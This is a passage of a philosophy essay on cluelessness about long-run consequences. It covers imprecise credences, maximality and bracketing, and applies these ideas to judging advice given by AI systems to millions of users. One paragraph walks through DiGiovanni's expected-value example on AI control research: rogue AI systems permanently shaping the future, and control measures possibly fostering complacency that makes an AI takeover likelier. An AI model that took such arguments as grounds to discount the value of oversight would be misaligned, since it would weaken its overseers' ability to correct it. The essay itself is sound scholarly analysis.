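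Lenman also objects to treating ignorance like knowledge. The expected value of an act's distant effects is zero if we know there are none, but also if they are enormous and we have no idea whether they are good or bad. Chappell agrees these situations are very different, but thinks they call for different attitudes and not different choices. Someone facing enormous unknown effects should feel much more uneasy and want more information.

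We can calculate the value of that information. Suppose that R, the effect after the horizon, is equally likely to be +1,000 or −1,000. An adviser who cannot learn the sign of R should recommend moving, for an expected gain of 0.32. An adviser who could learn it in advance would recommend moving only when R was positive, for an average gain of about 500. So it is not irrational to wish we knew more, even if we should give the same advice until we do.

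Joanna Burch-Brown made a statistical reply to Lenman in "Clues for Consequentialists" (2014). As Shiller summarises it, a single action may have massive and unpredictable consequences, but we can know something about the typical consequences of a type of action.

This reply is particularly relevant to AI systems because they give similar answers to many people. Suppose a system gives one kind of advice rather than another in 10,000 answers. Each answer has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and a separate random walk of 10,000 distant effects. The foreseeable benefits add up to 10,000, and the distant effects have a combined standard deviation of 10,000, so the total is positive about 84% of the time. With a million answers, the foreseeable benefits are ten times the standard deviation, and a negative total is practically impossible. An evaluator could then be almost certain that the policy was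 objectively better, while the probability that any individual answer was better stayed close to 50%.

Repetition averages out only the chance effects. If each distant effect had a 49% chance of being good instead of 50%, each piece of advice would do an expected 200 units of harm for its 1 unit of benefit, and giving it a million times would almost certainly lead to disaster. Burch-Brown's reply works if we know how a type of action tends to turn out in the long run, but we can usually observe only how it turns out in the short run.

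### Must a moral theory guide action?

As Chappell reconstructs it, Lenman's argument also assumes that an adequate moral theory has to guide us, so it can't give us reasons we have no way of discovering. Chappell rejects this. He imagines that you must pull a magic lever left or right. The fate of the world depends on your choice, but you can't find out which direction saves it. It would be odd to conclude from this that the fate of the world doesn't matter, rather than that you are in a bad position.

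Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in a world independent of our minds. We may be unable to prove that the world is as it seems, but few people take this as proof that no such world exists.

Lenman thinks unforeseeable consequences matter in the way that earthquakes and meteor impacts do, and that Hitler's crimes have no place in a discussion of the moral failings of Richard, who saved Hitler's ancestor. He seems right that we shouldn't blame Richard for the Holocaust. But we can still care whether it happened, and Chappell is right that a decent person would want fewer earthquakes and fewer dictators.

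A harder challenge is to expected value itself. The MIT notes report Lenman's view that choosing by expected value could be justified only if it actually led to the best results, which we can't know. The notes suggest that expected value might instead be part of what makes an act right, and not merely a method for finding the right act. Chappell argues that no alternative we could identify would do better in the long run, because if we could identify one, following it would have the higher expected value. This argument is close to true by definition. It addresses what to do with a set of probabilities, but gives no reason to trust them.

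It is more reasonable to demand guidance from a standard for evaluating AI outputs than from a moral theory. A developer who has to choose between two versions of a system this week needs a standard that gives an answer in time. Expected value can do this, at least where the probabilities are clear enough, but actual value over all time can't. This is a reason to choose by expected value, but it doesn't make the actual future any less important.

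### Are any cases really simple?

Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's simple cases turn into complex ones, in which we have real reasons to expect better long-run effects from each option and no clear way to weigh those reasons. In his example of the old lady crossing the road, researchers might discover that old ladies tell their grandchildren about kind strangers, that children who hear such stories grow up more charitable, and that charitable adults are more drawn to effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Greaves treats the long-run effects of that movement's donations as a complex case.

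The story about the grandchildren has no equally plausible counterpart, since it would be strange to think that refusing to help an old lady was as likely to make her grandchildren charitable as helping her. The same problem arises with the two patches for a hospital's booking program. A delay of a few seconds might change who is born, and any story in which this favors one patch has an equally plausible counterpart favoring the other. But the slower patch also wastes a few seconds of every patient's time, and no comparable effect counts against the faster one.

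Yim's objection is strong if we have to classify whole decisions as simple or complex, since it is hard to think of a realistic decision without some lopsided effect. It is less damaging if we classify individual effects instead. The slower patch has chance effects on conceptions, for which p equals q, and a predictable effect on waiting times, for which p and q differ. An evaluator can ignore the chance effects and count the effect on waiting times. So the symmetry argument never applies to a whole decision, only to the effects that remain after the evaluator has looked for reasons why p and q might differ. The dictator example showed that even a slight difference could matter.

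For the woman with the job offer, the argument covers everything that follows from the slight delays she causes other drivers. Any story in which her drive leads to a tyrant can be matched by one in which staying at home does. An evaluator who judges the system's answer by its expected consequences can therefore ignore these effects, and "go" keeps its advantage of 0.32 if nothing else has been overlooked.

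The evaluator can't then conclude that "go" turned out best. Suppose that after ten years she is better off by 2 than she would have been at home. If the later chance effects follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000, the expected total is still +2, but the probability that "go" was objectively better is only about 50.1%.

The move may also have lopsided effects. Her new firm might develop a technology that does lasting good or lasting harm, and living in the city might change how many children she has, not just which ones. Greaves gives the choice of which job to accept as one of her everyday examples of complex cluelessness.

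## What if there are reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects?

Suppose people who move to big cities for work tend to have fewer children than they would have had at home. Then an AI system that tells the woman to take the job makes a slightly smaller population slightly more likely. That might be good because people use up land and fuel, or bad because people also have ideas and most people are glad to be alive. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments against each other.

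This is complex cluelessness. Greaves gives three conditions for it: there are some reasons to expect substantially better long-run effects from one of two acts, some reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, charity evaluators ranked it near the top, and in their standard calculation they counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But a child who survives malaria may live for another sixty years and have children of her own, while parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. The nets could therefore raise or lower the population, and either change could be good or bad. Another risk is that people may stop demanding health care from their own government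 if foreigners pay for it. Greaves thinks these effects together may well be larger than the benefit to the child who survives.

### Why indifference doesn't help

The principle of indifference worked for chance effects because any effect we could imagine one option having was equally plausible for the other. The arguments about population lack this symmetry, because "more people means more inventors" and "more people means fewer fish" are claims about different things, with different evidence behind them. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires you to have a credence of 0.5 in a claim just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

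Adding a small bonus shows the difference. If you have to pick one of two identical closed boxes and someone offers you an extra pound for taking the left one, you should take it, because any bonus breaks an exact tie. Now suppose you have to decide whether the world's population should be larger or smaller in 2100, and someone offers you a pound for choosing "larger". Hardly anyone would think that the pound settled the matter, so we don't seem to regard the two populations as equally good in expectation.

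### Sets of probabilities

A credence of 0.5 that saving a child from malaria makes the population of 2100 larger seems reasonable, but so do 0.4 and 0.7. An orthodox Bayesian, who holds that a rational person has a single probability for everything, would tell you to settle on a number and then choose whatever has the highest expected value. Greaves concedes that this may be the right response. If it is, complex cluelessness is nothing special, and we have no good reason to feel uncomfortable about it.

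The alternative is to have imprecise credences, which represent your beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. The set contains every function that your evidence leaves open. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) defend this model in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, arguing that any single number would be arbitrary and that a range reflects thin or conflicting evidence more faithfully.

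Someone with a set of probability functions has a set of expected values for each option, so the rule "choose the option with the highest expected value" no longer makes sense. Maximality, the most natural replacement, permits an option unless another option has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set.

Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two donations. One is to the Against Malaria Foundation. The other is to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. The donor is unsure whether resources will run out, which would be terrible for future generations:

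| | Malaria child | Wish child | Future if resources run out | Future if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor gives to the wish charity, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. The expected value is therefore

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

If the donor gives to the malaria charity, the population may grow, and the donor's probabilities of depletion run from 0.3 to 0.8. Call this probability p. The expected value is

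10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

which is 15 when p is 0.3 and −60 when p is 0.8. Since 6 lies between −60 and 15, neither charity is better on every function, and maximality permits both.

Counting only the two children, the malaria charity is ahead by 10 to 1. It loses that lead once p exceeds 0.36, so the donor only has to suspect that a donation raises the risk of depletion by more than six percentage points. No real donation could raise it that much, but Kollin and colleagues say that their specific numbers are largely unimportant, and the comparison has the same structure if the change in probability is tiny and the stakes are correspondingly vast. The example also leaves out the possibility that saving children makes depletion less likely. Including that would raise the upper end of the malaria charity's range without changing the lower end, so both donations would still be permissible.

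The two options aren't equally good, though. If they were, raising the wish charity's value from 6 to 7 would make it the better one. But 7 is still between −60 and 15, so maximality correctly implies that the extra pound doesn't settle the choice.

Greaves objects to maximality for a different reason. Buridan's ass starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay, whereas sensible people just pick one without worry. If maximality permits both donations, the donor should apparently feel just as relaxed, yet people in this position often feel real discomfort. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which forbids any option that another option beats on even one function, but it would forbid both donations. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether each donation is permissible, since this at least explains why the donor feels lost. But she notes that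 everyday choices, such as whether to have children or give up caffeine, meet the same three conditions, and most people make them without much distress. The discomfort may therefore not be a reliable guide to anything.

### Bednets and wishes

Kollin and colleagues took the donation case from *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019), which argues that real donors are in this position. The case compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-A-Wish, and it is hard to think of a comparison that looks easier. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Make-A-Wish spent about $7,500 on an average wish, and one wish, in which a five-year-old who had been treated for leukaemia spent a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco, cost $105,000.

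Mogensen argues that these reasons are hard to weigh, starting with the evidence on population. Many studies find that parents respond to falling child mortality by having fewer children, but some find that the fall in births doesn't fully make up for the children who survive. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so counting how many support each side won't settle the effect on population size. Even if we knew that effect, we would still have to weigh historical evidence linking larger populations with more technical innovation against conservation research linking them with the loss of species. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is good in itself that additional happy people exist.

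All of that concerns the next century or so, but Mogensen also considers the risk of human extinction. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, so a change of one in 10¹⁶ is worth at least one life. A donor who wants to rely on the obvious benefit of bednets would need to be confident that their indirect effects don't raise the risk of extinction by even that much. Nobody could confidently rule out a change that small in either direction. So Mogensen thinks it plausible that a reasonable set of probability functions includes at least one on which the wish charity is better. If it does, and maximality is correct, a perfectly impartial donor is not required to prefer saving lives from malaria.

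Mogensen doesn't claim to have proved this. There is no accepted theory of how wide a set of probabilities should be, and he admits that his argument rests largely on intuition. He doesn't insist that maximality is correct either, only that nobody has ruled it out. One rival rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the donation case, that means comparing −60 with 6 and granting wishes, which seems far too pessimistic a way to choose. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the malaria charity is the better choice, but he can't find a decision theory that supports this belief, gives the long run due weight and reflects how little we know.

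### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the authors of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, set out a more general argument in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. It concerns preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of everything that two actions might lead to. It has three premises:

- **Normative premise:** To justify such a preference for one action over another, you need some reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself would assign it the higher expected value. This idealised self has your evidence but can add up all the possible consequences.
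- **Conceptual premise:** If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equally. The actions are then incomparable.
- **Empirical premise:** Our understanding of the consequences is in fact that coarse, at least partly because of unawareness. We haven't conceived of many of the outcomes that matter.

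He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds. If so, you can't decide what to do out of impartial concern for all consequences. Other things can still matter, and you can still object to dishonesty or care about the person in front of you.

Unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. If you are uncertain about a horse race, you can still list the horses. A person in 1850 thinking about the long-run effects of coal could have listed smoke and mining accidents, but couldn't have given even a low probability to the warming of the atmosphere, because nobody had thought of it. DiGiovanni adds a catch-all hypothesis to cover everything people have failed to think of, but nobody can say how good or bad those possibilities are.

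His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are bad. On one set of guesses, this research makes it two percentage points less likely that rogue AI systems permanently shape the future, and one point more likely that well-meaning humans do. The research then has a net benefit of 0.0058 if a future shaped by those humans is worth 2 on his scale, but a net harm of 0.0122 if it is worth 0.2.

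It is strange to value a future shaped by well-meaning humans at 0.2 when the same guesses value one shaped by rogue AI systems at 0.7. Many people would reject the idea that rogue AI systems would do better with the future than well-meaning humans. But the research can come out harmful without that assumption. On these guesses, it lowers the probability of a future shaped by rogue AI systems by two percentage points and raises the probability of one shaped by well-meaning humans by only one, while most of the other point goes to futures worth 0. The research therefore does harm whenever a future shaped by well-meaning humans is worth less than about 1.42, roughly twice the value of one shaped by rogue AI systems. DiGiovanni also allows that research on control might make companies complacent or speed up the development of dangerous systems, making an AI takeover more likely. People who work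 on AI risk take those possibilities seriously.

### Objections to imprecision

If having a set of probabilities for a claim leads to foolish choices, we should have a single probability instead. Mogensen recounts an argument of this kind by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, you know you are about to be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A pays $15 if some claim H is false and costs you $10 if H is true. Bet B pays $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if H is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to turn both down.

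If p is your probability for H, the bets have these expected values:

A: 15 − 25p

B: 25p − 10

The two bets' expected values always add up to $5, so a person with a single probability will find at least one bet worth taking. But suppose your set of probabilities runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has a negative expected value when p is above 0.6, and bet B does when p is below 0.4. Maximality therefore permits you to decline A and then decline B, which means missing the $5 you would have gained by taking both.

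Money pumps raise the same problem over a series of trades. A donor might hold a voucher worth 7 for the wish charity. She may swap it for a malaria voucher, since the two are incomparable. She may then swap that for a wish voucher worth 6. Each trade is permissible, but she ends up with less than she started with.

DiGiovanni replies that such arguments assume decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what happened before. He finds this much less plausible than his own premises. A donor who remembers giving up a voucher worth 7 can refuse one worth 6. The reply seems to work for Elga's bets as well. Taking both bets is better than declining both on every probability function, so maximality forbids the plan of declining both, and you can avoid the loss by choosing a plan and sticking to it. The drawback is that you may have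 to turn down a trade that would have been fine if your past had been different.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis argues that imprecise credences are too sceptical to be useful. If a thousand probability functions in the set favour an option and one does not, that one is enough to block a verdict in its favour. Evidence may not help either. Suppose we start with a set that includes every possible view about a coin of unknown bias, then toss the coin a hundred times and get ninety heads. A single probability function would typically have moved close to 0.9, but the set still contains some function that treats the coin as though it had already landed tails a million times, so the range hardly shrinks. Ten good studies on bednets and population growth could likewise leave the range almost unchanged.

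Lewis also points out that we can usually tell which members of the set are more reasonable. A person who isn't sure whether the chance of rain is 0.05 or 0.7 typically has some idea of which is closer to the truth. He thinks we do better to turn such impressions into a single best guess.

DiGiovanni asks where the weights for this averaging come from. If picking one probability was arbitrary, picking one way of weighting the probabilities seems equally arbitrary. This is a fair question about the effects of bednets on the year 3000, but it is less convincing as a defence of the stubborn coin-watcher, whom nearly everyone would exclude from the set after ninety heads.

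Lewis's other evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro before 2019, though he knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries. No such referendum was scheduled, and he received a Brier score of 0.02. This score adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so lower is better, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5. Over all his forecasts he averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions got about 0.32. So people can make useful guesses even when they feel lost, including on questions where someone with a wide set of probabilities would have refused to bet.

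DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence that our guesses about the long run are better than nothing. But he notes that those guesses may track something other than the truth, such as which ideas interest us, and he thinks it is ambiguous how to balance the two considerations. Lewis's questions also resolved within a year or so, whereas no one has ever been able to check a forecast about the effects of bednets over a thousand years.

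Lewis thinks people should do more than assign a credence and move on. He distinguishes resilient credences, which further thought wouldn't change, from fragile ones, which a little research might change. On his account, simple cluelessness involves resilient credences and complex cluelessness involves fragile ones. If most of the value of a donation depends on how population growth affects the world, then another study of population growth is worth far more than a more precise estimate of how many deaths the nets prevent. This seems like good advice whether or not credences should be precise. But it no longer helps once there is no more research to do. Lewis would then act on his best guess, while DiGiovanni would say that there isn't one.

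### Objections to the unawareness argument

Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2025 that unawareness is not a more fundamental problem for expected value than uncertainty is, because in both cases we lack information about what will happen but can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that trade-offs require outcomes we can specify. Under uncertainty, we can do this and then argue about the probabilities, but a catch-all for outcomes we haven't thought of has no definite value to use in the calculation.

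Others have hoped that the effects we haven't thought of cancel in expectation, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing their direction is different from knowing that they balance. If you discover an unexpected way your favourite project could backfire, you should probably become more suspicious of the possibilities you haven't found, though it is unclear how much more. People also find the possibilities that their friends discuss and that make good stories, so the ones they know about aren't a random sample.

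This is a good answer to anyone who claims an exact balance, but the argument may also imply that we are clueless about ordinary choices, such as whether to eat a sandwich. You have never eaten that particular sandwich before, and there might be something about it that you haven't conceived of. DiGiovanni says the difference is one of degree. We understand sandwiches and have long eaten them safely, so no reasonable way of filling in the details favors not eating, whereas different reasonable ways of filling in the details of the far future favor different choices. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on an empirical premise about how coarse our understanding is, and nobody has a method for measuring that.

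In August 2026 a competition invited people to attack the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that it drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument about mixed actions, which use a lottery to choose between other actions. Suppose you have no idea whether X is true, so that your probabilities for it run from below 0.01 to above 0.99, and you can do one of three things:

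- save 100 people if X is true
- save 100 people if X is false
- save 1 person for certain

Neither gamble beats the certain rescue on every function. But you could toss a coin to decide which gamble to take. Whatever p is, the coin toss then saves

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

people in expectation, which is better than 1 on every function in the set. You are therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the certain rescue, however clueless you are about X.

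Thornley generalises this. Under standard assumptions, if an action is not the best available on any function in your set, some lottery over the other actions beats it on all of them. He thinks many ordinary actions are like this. For example, you would need a strange belief about the number five to think that exactly $5 is a better donation to Make-A-Wish than both $4.99 and $5.01. He advises choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one function, which in practice often means making a best guess and acting on it.

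The coin toss refutes the claim that cluelessness rules out every preference, but it is less clear how much this matters in practice. One judge replied that being best on a single function is very weak support for an option. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another that favours campaigning for a pause. The judge would not let such weak support override other moral views.

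Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, raised the complaint about vetoes again. Suppose an act's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group. Under maximality, doing nothing is still permissible. Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees, and suggests that one simple way to achieve this is to compare the midpoints of the two options' ranges.

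In the donation case, the malaria charity's range of −60 to 15 has a midpoint of −22.5, so the wish charity, at 6, would win. But if the highest probability of depletion were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the range would be 0 to 15 and the midpoint 7.5, so the malaria charity would win. The verdict depends on exactly where the range ends, which is what people with imprecise credences are least able to say. The judges raised this worry too. Vinding is still right that the torture case looks terrible for maximality.

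The organisers didn't award a further prize of up to $50,000, and Aldred and Tremlett say the judges' minds had not significantly changed. The judges were DiGiovanni, his co-author Jesse Clifton, and Mogensen. Their comments are careful and often generous, but all three had already written in support of some version of the problem, so their verdict is not independent.

### Causes that work almost anywhere

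Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, uses a distinction from the philosophy of causation to argue that the problem doesn't extend as far as bednets. A causal link is insensitive if it would still hold in many different circumstances, and sensitive if a small change would break it. Flicking a switch turns on the light whatever the weather, and smoking causes cancer in all sorts of people, so those links are insensitive. The link between helping an old lady across the road and the birth of a particular child is sensitive, because the birth also depends on thousands of other details of that day.

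Friederich suggests that simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive causes and complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive ones. This makes sense, since you can have a reason to expect an effect only if its cause works in a fairly regular way. He allows exceptions, such as a traveller at an unmarked fork who has no idea which road leads to the harbour. Her cluelessness is simple, even though each road always leads to the same place.

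He then divides the worry about bednets into three:

- **Saving lives in poor countries leads to ecological collapse.** Writers predicted this in the 1940s and 1960s. Since then life expectancy has risen, child mortality has fallen, and no collapse on the scale they predicted has followed.
- **The nets have bad side effects where the charity works.** GiveWell looked for insecticide resistance, damage to local net sellers, unfair treatment of communities, and skilled workers leaving more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.
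- **A child whom the nets save grows up to be a brutal military leader.** This depends on countless coincidences, so it is simple cluelessness and the donor can ignore it.

Systematic effects leave evidence, so if nets do some kind of harm wherever people hand them out, somebody can look for that harm.

This reassures a donor about the next few decades more than it answers Mogensen. There is no record of how bednets affect the risk of extinction, and fifty good years are weak evidence about the next thousand. Friederich would reply that direct attempts to improve the distant future, which Greaves has recommended as a response to complex cluelessness, fare even worse. His example against her is research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. It might prevent some warming, or it might persuade governments that they can go on burning coal, and even a small trial could persuade them. Similarly,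 a careful AI company might race to stay ahead of careless ones and so bring dangerous systems into the world sooner. Each of these mechanisms is fairly reliable on its own, but nobody knows their net effect.

### When one assistant advises millions

Friederich was writing about charities and attempts to shape the distant future, so applying his distinction to everyday AI advice is an inference from his argument, though a fairly direct one.

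A friend who tells everyone to take the risky job in the big city affects a few dozen people, but an AI assistant with the same habit may advise a hundred million. The resulting push towards big cities is an insensitive effect, meaning that it doesn't depend on details such as the traffic on a particular morning, and it will probably appear wherever people use the assistant. It also has no twin to cancel it out, because it would be odd to think that telling people to stay where they are was just as likely to move them to the city.

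Dependence is another plausible effect of this kind. Suppose a developer has to choose between an assistant that tells people what to do and one that asks them questions until they make up their own minds. More people will probably come to rely on the first. They might make better decisions and spend the time they save on something more enjoyable. Or they might lose the habit of judging for themselves and fail to notice when the assistant is wrong.

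If the assistant also gives everyone the same arguments about politics, opinions may become more uniform. That could help people agree where they need to. It could also silence the few people with fringe views who would have turned out to be right. In both cases, all three of Greaves's conditions seem to hold.

Suppose that answering "go" has the foreseeable advantage of 0.32 from the job example, and that the evaluator's expected values for the systematic long-run effects of each answer range from −0.5 to +0.3. The expected total for one answer then ranges from −0.18 to +0.62, so maximality permits both "go" and "stay". The systematic effects hardly change how a single answer turns out, because the chance effects are far larger. If the chance effects have a standard deviation of 1,000 and are independent from one answer to the next, their combined standard deviation over a hundred million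 answers is 10 million. The expected total over those answers ranges from −18 million to +62 million, so the systematic effects that nobody can weigh are no longer a small part of the outcome.

Maximality doesn't always give this result when the evidence conflicts. If the long-run effects ranged only from −0.1 to +0.3, "go" would be better on every function. An evaluator therefore has to ask how bad the systematic effects could reasonably be, as well as whether there are arguments on both sides.

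Some of them can be studied, as Friederich would expect. A developer could give each version of the assistant to half of its users, wait a year, and test how well people in each group make decisions without it. Uniformity of opinion is harder to study this way because the two groups talk to each other, read the same newspapers and vote in the same elections. A developer would have to compare whole communities, and there are far fewer communities than users. Even if it could measure perfectly how far opinions had converged, it still wouldn't know whether that convergence would make the next century better or worse.

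## Is it rational to set aside the effects one is clueless about?

If nobody can tell whether the long-run effects of a donation are good or bad, a donor may want to leave them out and decide by everything else. The donor would then compare saving a child from malaria with granting a child's wish, and would easily choose the malaria charity. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing, and they have tried to develop it into a theory of rational choice.

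Bracketing an effect differs from assuming that it cancels in expectation. If the effects on future generations cancelled, the malaria charity would have the higher expected value. Someone who brackets them admits that the totals can't be compared, and chooses the malaria charity anyway. So bracketing is an alternative to maximising expected value and needs its own defence.

### Two versions

The theory divides the world into beneficiaries, which may be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. For a group S of beneficiaries, let V(A, S) be the expected total value of option A for S on one probability function. The comparison between A and B is determinate for S if one option is at least as good for S as the other on every function in the set.

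Bottom-up bracketing starts with individuals. It keeps everyone for whom the comparison is determinate, drops everyone else, and adds up what remains:

K = {i : the comparison between A and B is determinate for i}

A beats B if V(A, K) ≥ V(B, K) on every function, and V(A, K) > V(B, K) on at least one.

Top-down bracketing starts with the maximal groups. A group is maximal if the comparison is determinate for it but not for any larger group that contains it. There may be several maximal groups, and they may overlap.

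A beats B if V(A, S) ≥ V(B, S) on every function for every maximal group S, and V(A, S) > V(B, S) on at least one function for at least one such group.

If the maximal groups disagree, top-down bracketing does not rank the options. Suppose option A helps Ann only if a coin lands heads, option B helps Ben just as much, but only if it lands tails, and the coin could have any bias. A is determinately better for Ann and B is determinately better for Ben, but it is indeterminate which is better for the two of them together. Neither version of bracketing can then rank the options.

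In the donation case, the beneficiaries are the child with malaria, the child with a wish, and future generations. Kollin and colleagues conclude that both versions drop future generations, which leaves 10 for the malaria charity against 1 for the wish charity.

Their numbers don't quite produce that result. The expected value for future generations is 50 − 150p, where p is the probability of depletion. That is 5 with the wish and between −70 and 5 with the nets, so the nets are never better for future generations and are worse on nearly every probability function. Because that comparison is determinate, neither version drops future generations or yields a verdict.

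This is easy to repair. The extra people might include inventors who make depletion less likely, so the range of p for the nets could start at 0.2 instead of 0.3. The nets would then give future generations between −70 and 20, while the wish would give them 5. Because 5 lies within that range, the comparison is indeterminate. Both versions therefore drop it, and the nets come out better by 10 to 1.

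But starting the range at 0.29 would work as well. A worry that the long-run effects are bad can block the verdict for the nets, but if the range also allows a slight hope that they are good, bracketing sets the worry aside entirely, even though the worst case is just as bad. Anyone who relies on bracketing has to accept that a trivial change in the range can have this effect.

### Rejecting an option that is better whatever happens

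The two versions come apart in another of the paper's examples, which is easier to follow with names and a coin of completely unknown bias:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is determinately better for Ann. It is better for Ben only if the probability of heads is above 2/3, and better for Cal only if it is below 1/3, so both of their comparisons are indeterminate. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside the effects on Ben and Cal and chooses A because it is better for Ann. But B produces a total of 20 and A a total of 11, however the coin lands. Choosing A therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that you shouldn't choose an option whose total is worse in every state of the world.

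Top-down bracketing avoids the mistake, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it. The comparison is determinate for the three people together, so top-down bracketing keeps them all and chooses B. But it has an odd result of its own when we add Dee, who is in exactly Ann's position. It then favours A for Ann and Ben as a pair, and A for Cal and Dee as a pair, but B for all four. The authors accept this because Ben and Cal provide a strong reason for B only when we consider them together.

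*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay from the August 2026 competition, defends the bottom-up version. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people, so we should first ask what each person's whole prospect supports and then add up the answers. Ann could object if we chose B, but given what we know, neither Ben nor Cal could object to either choice. On this view, two people with no complaint should not outvote the one who has one.

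Impartial Partially uses a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to show that totals can miss something. In this case, there are infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and each becomes 100 units better off. There is still exactly one person at every level, so the distribution hasn't changed, but it would be absurd to say that nothing had improved. Such cases show that it can matter who gets what, though the essay acknowledges that they don't establish bottom-up bracketing by themselves.

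The coin case still seems to count against the bottom-up version. If Ben and Cal could agree in advance to share whatever they got, each would receive 10 under B and 5 under A, so both would ask for B. The bottom-up verdict also doesn't depend on how much Ben and Cal have at stake. If we multiply their numbers by a million, their comparisons remain indeterminate, and bottom-up bracketing still favors A, which gives Ann one more unit but lowers the total by 9,999,999.

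### Does an unresolved comparison count for nothing?

An objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden applies to both versions. When the reasons concerning someone are neither stronger on one side nor exactly balanced, there is no tie for a further reason to break. So if nobody can tell which donation is better for future generations, it doesn't follow that the effect on the malaria child settles the matter.

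Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a model of weighing reasons that they reject. On their proposal, an indeterminate comparison provides no reason either way. That makes the proposal consistent but does little to support it. They say their main support is that bracketing fits common sense in cases of cluelessness.

DiGiovanni has had doubts, though he is a co-author. Impartial Partially quotes him as saying that he still cares about the effects he can't compare, so he isn't sure he sees the "moral urgency" of acting on the rest. The essay answers that the same complaint would apply to ordinary risk. Suppose an act saves one life and has an equal chance of enormous long-run benefit or harm. Most people would think it urgent to save the life, even though they care about the long run and know that the actual long-run effect won't be zero.

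That comparison is helpful but inexact. With equal chances, we know that the long-run effects contribute zero on average. We don't know this when the range is −70 to 20, and some of the reasonable probabilities imply that saving the child does more harm than good.

### Going round in a circle

Both versions can also rank three options in a cycle. Here is the paper's example, again with a coin of unknown bias:

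| | Ann | Ben, if heads | Ben, if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We are clueless about whether A or B is better for Ben, so we set him aside and choose A, which is better for Ann. We are also clueless about whether B or C is better for Ben, so we choose B, which is again better for Ann. But C is better for Ben than A however the coin lands, and by enough to outweigh Ann's loss, so we count both people and choose C over A. These three choices form a cycle.

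If "beats" meant "is better than", many philosophers would call this cycle a contradiction. Kollin and colleagues avoid that by treating bracketing as a claim about which option to choose. For a single choice among all three options, they suggest a rule that forbids an option only if some rival beats it and everything it beats. No option in the cycle has such a rival, so all three are permissible.

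A series of choices causes more trouble. Suppose you have A and will get up to three offers:

1. You may swap A for A⁻, which is slightly worse than A for everyone. If you accept, the offers end.
2. If you refused, you may swap A for B, and the offers end.
3. If you refused again, you may swap A for C.

A careful planner reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because C beats A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So the first offer is a choice between A⁻ and B, and she accepts A⁻, which beats B because Ann still does better with it. This is a value pump because she ends up with a worse version of what she already had, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

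The authors reply that the planner should compare overall expected value before she brackets. She first rules out any plan that would have her take an outcome that is worse in total, on every probability function, than another she could still reach by an acceptable plan. She therefore can't plan to keep A to the end, because C is better in total on every function, and she can't plan to take A⁻ for the same reason. This leaves B and C. She then brackets, which sets aside the effects on Ben. Ann prefers B, so the planner refuses the first offer and accepts the second.

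The reply works, since this procedure never permits a plan that gives away value for nothing. But the result is peculiar. The planner rejects A⁻ because C is better, and then doesn't choose C. She also ends up with B, although bracketing ranks A⁻ above B when she compares just the two. Kollin and colleagues accept this, and they aren't confident that they have found the best way to extend bracketing to series of choices. They suspect that their method will sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would change which beneficiaries drop out, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to learn something before deciding.

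### People or places

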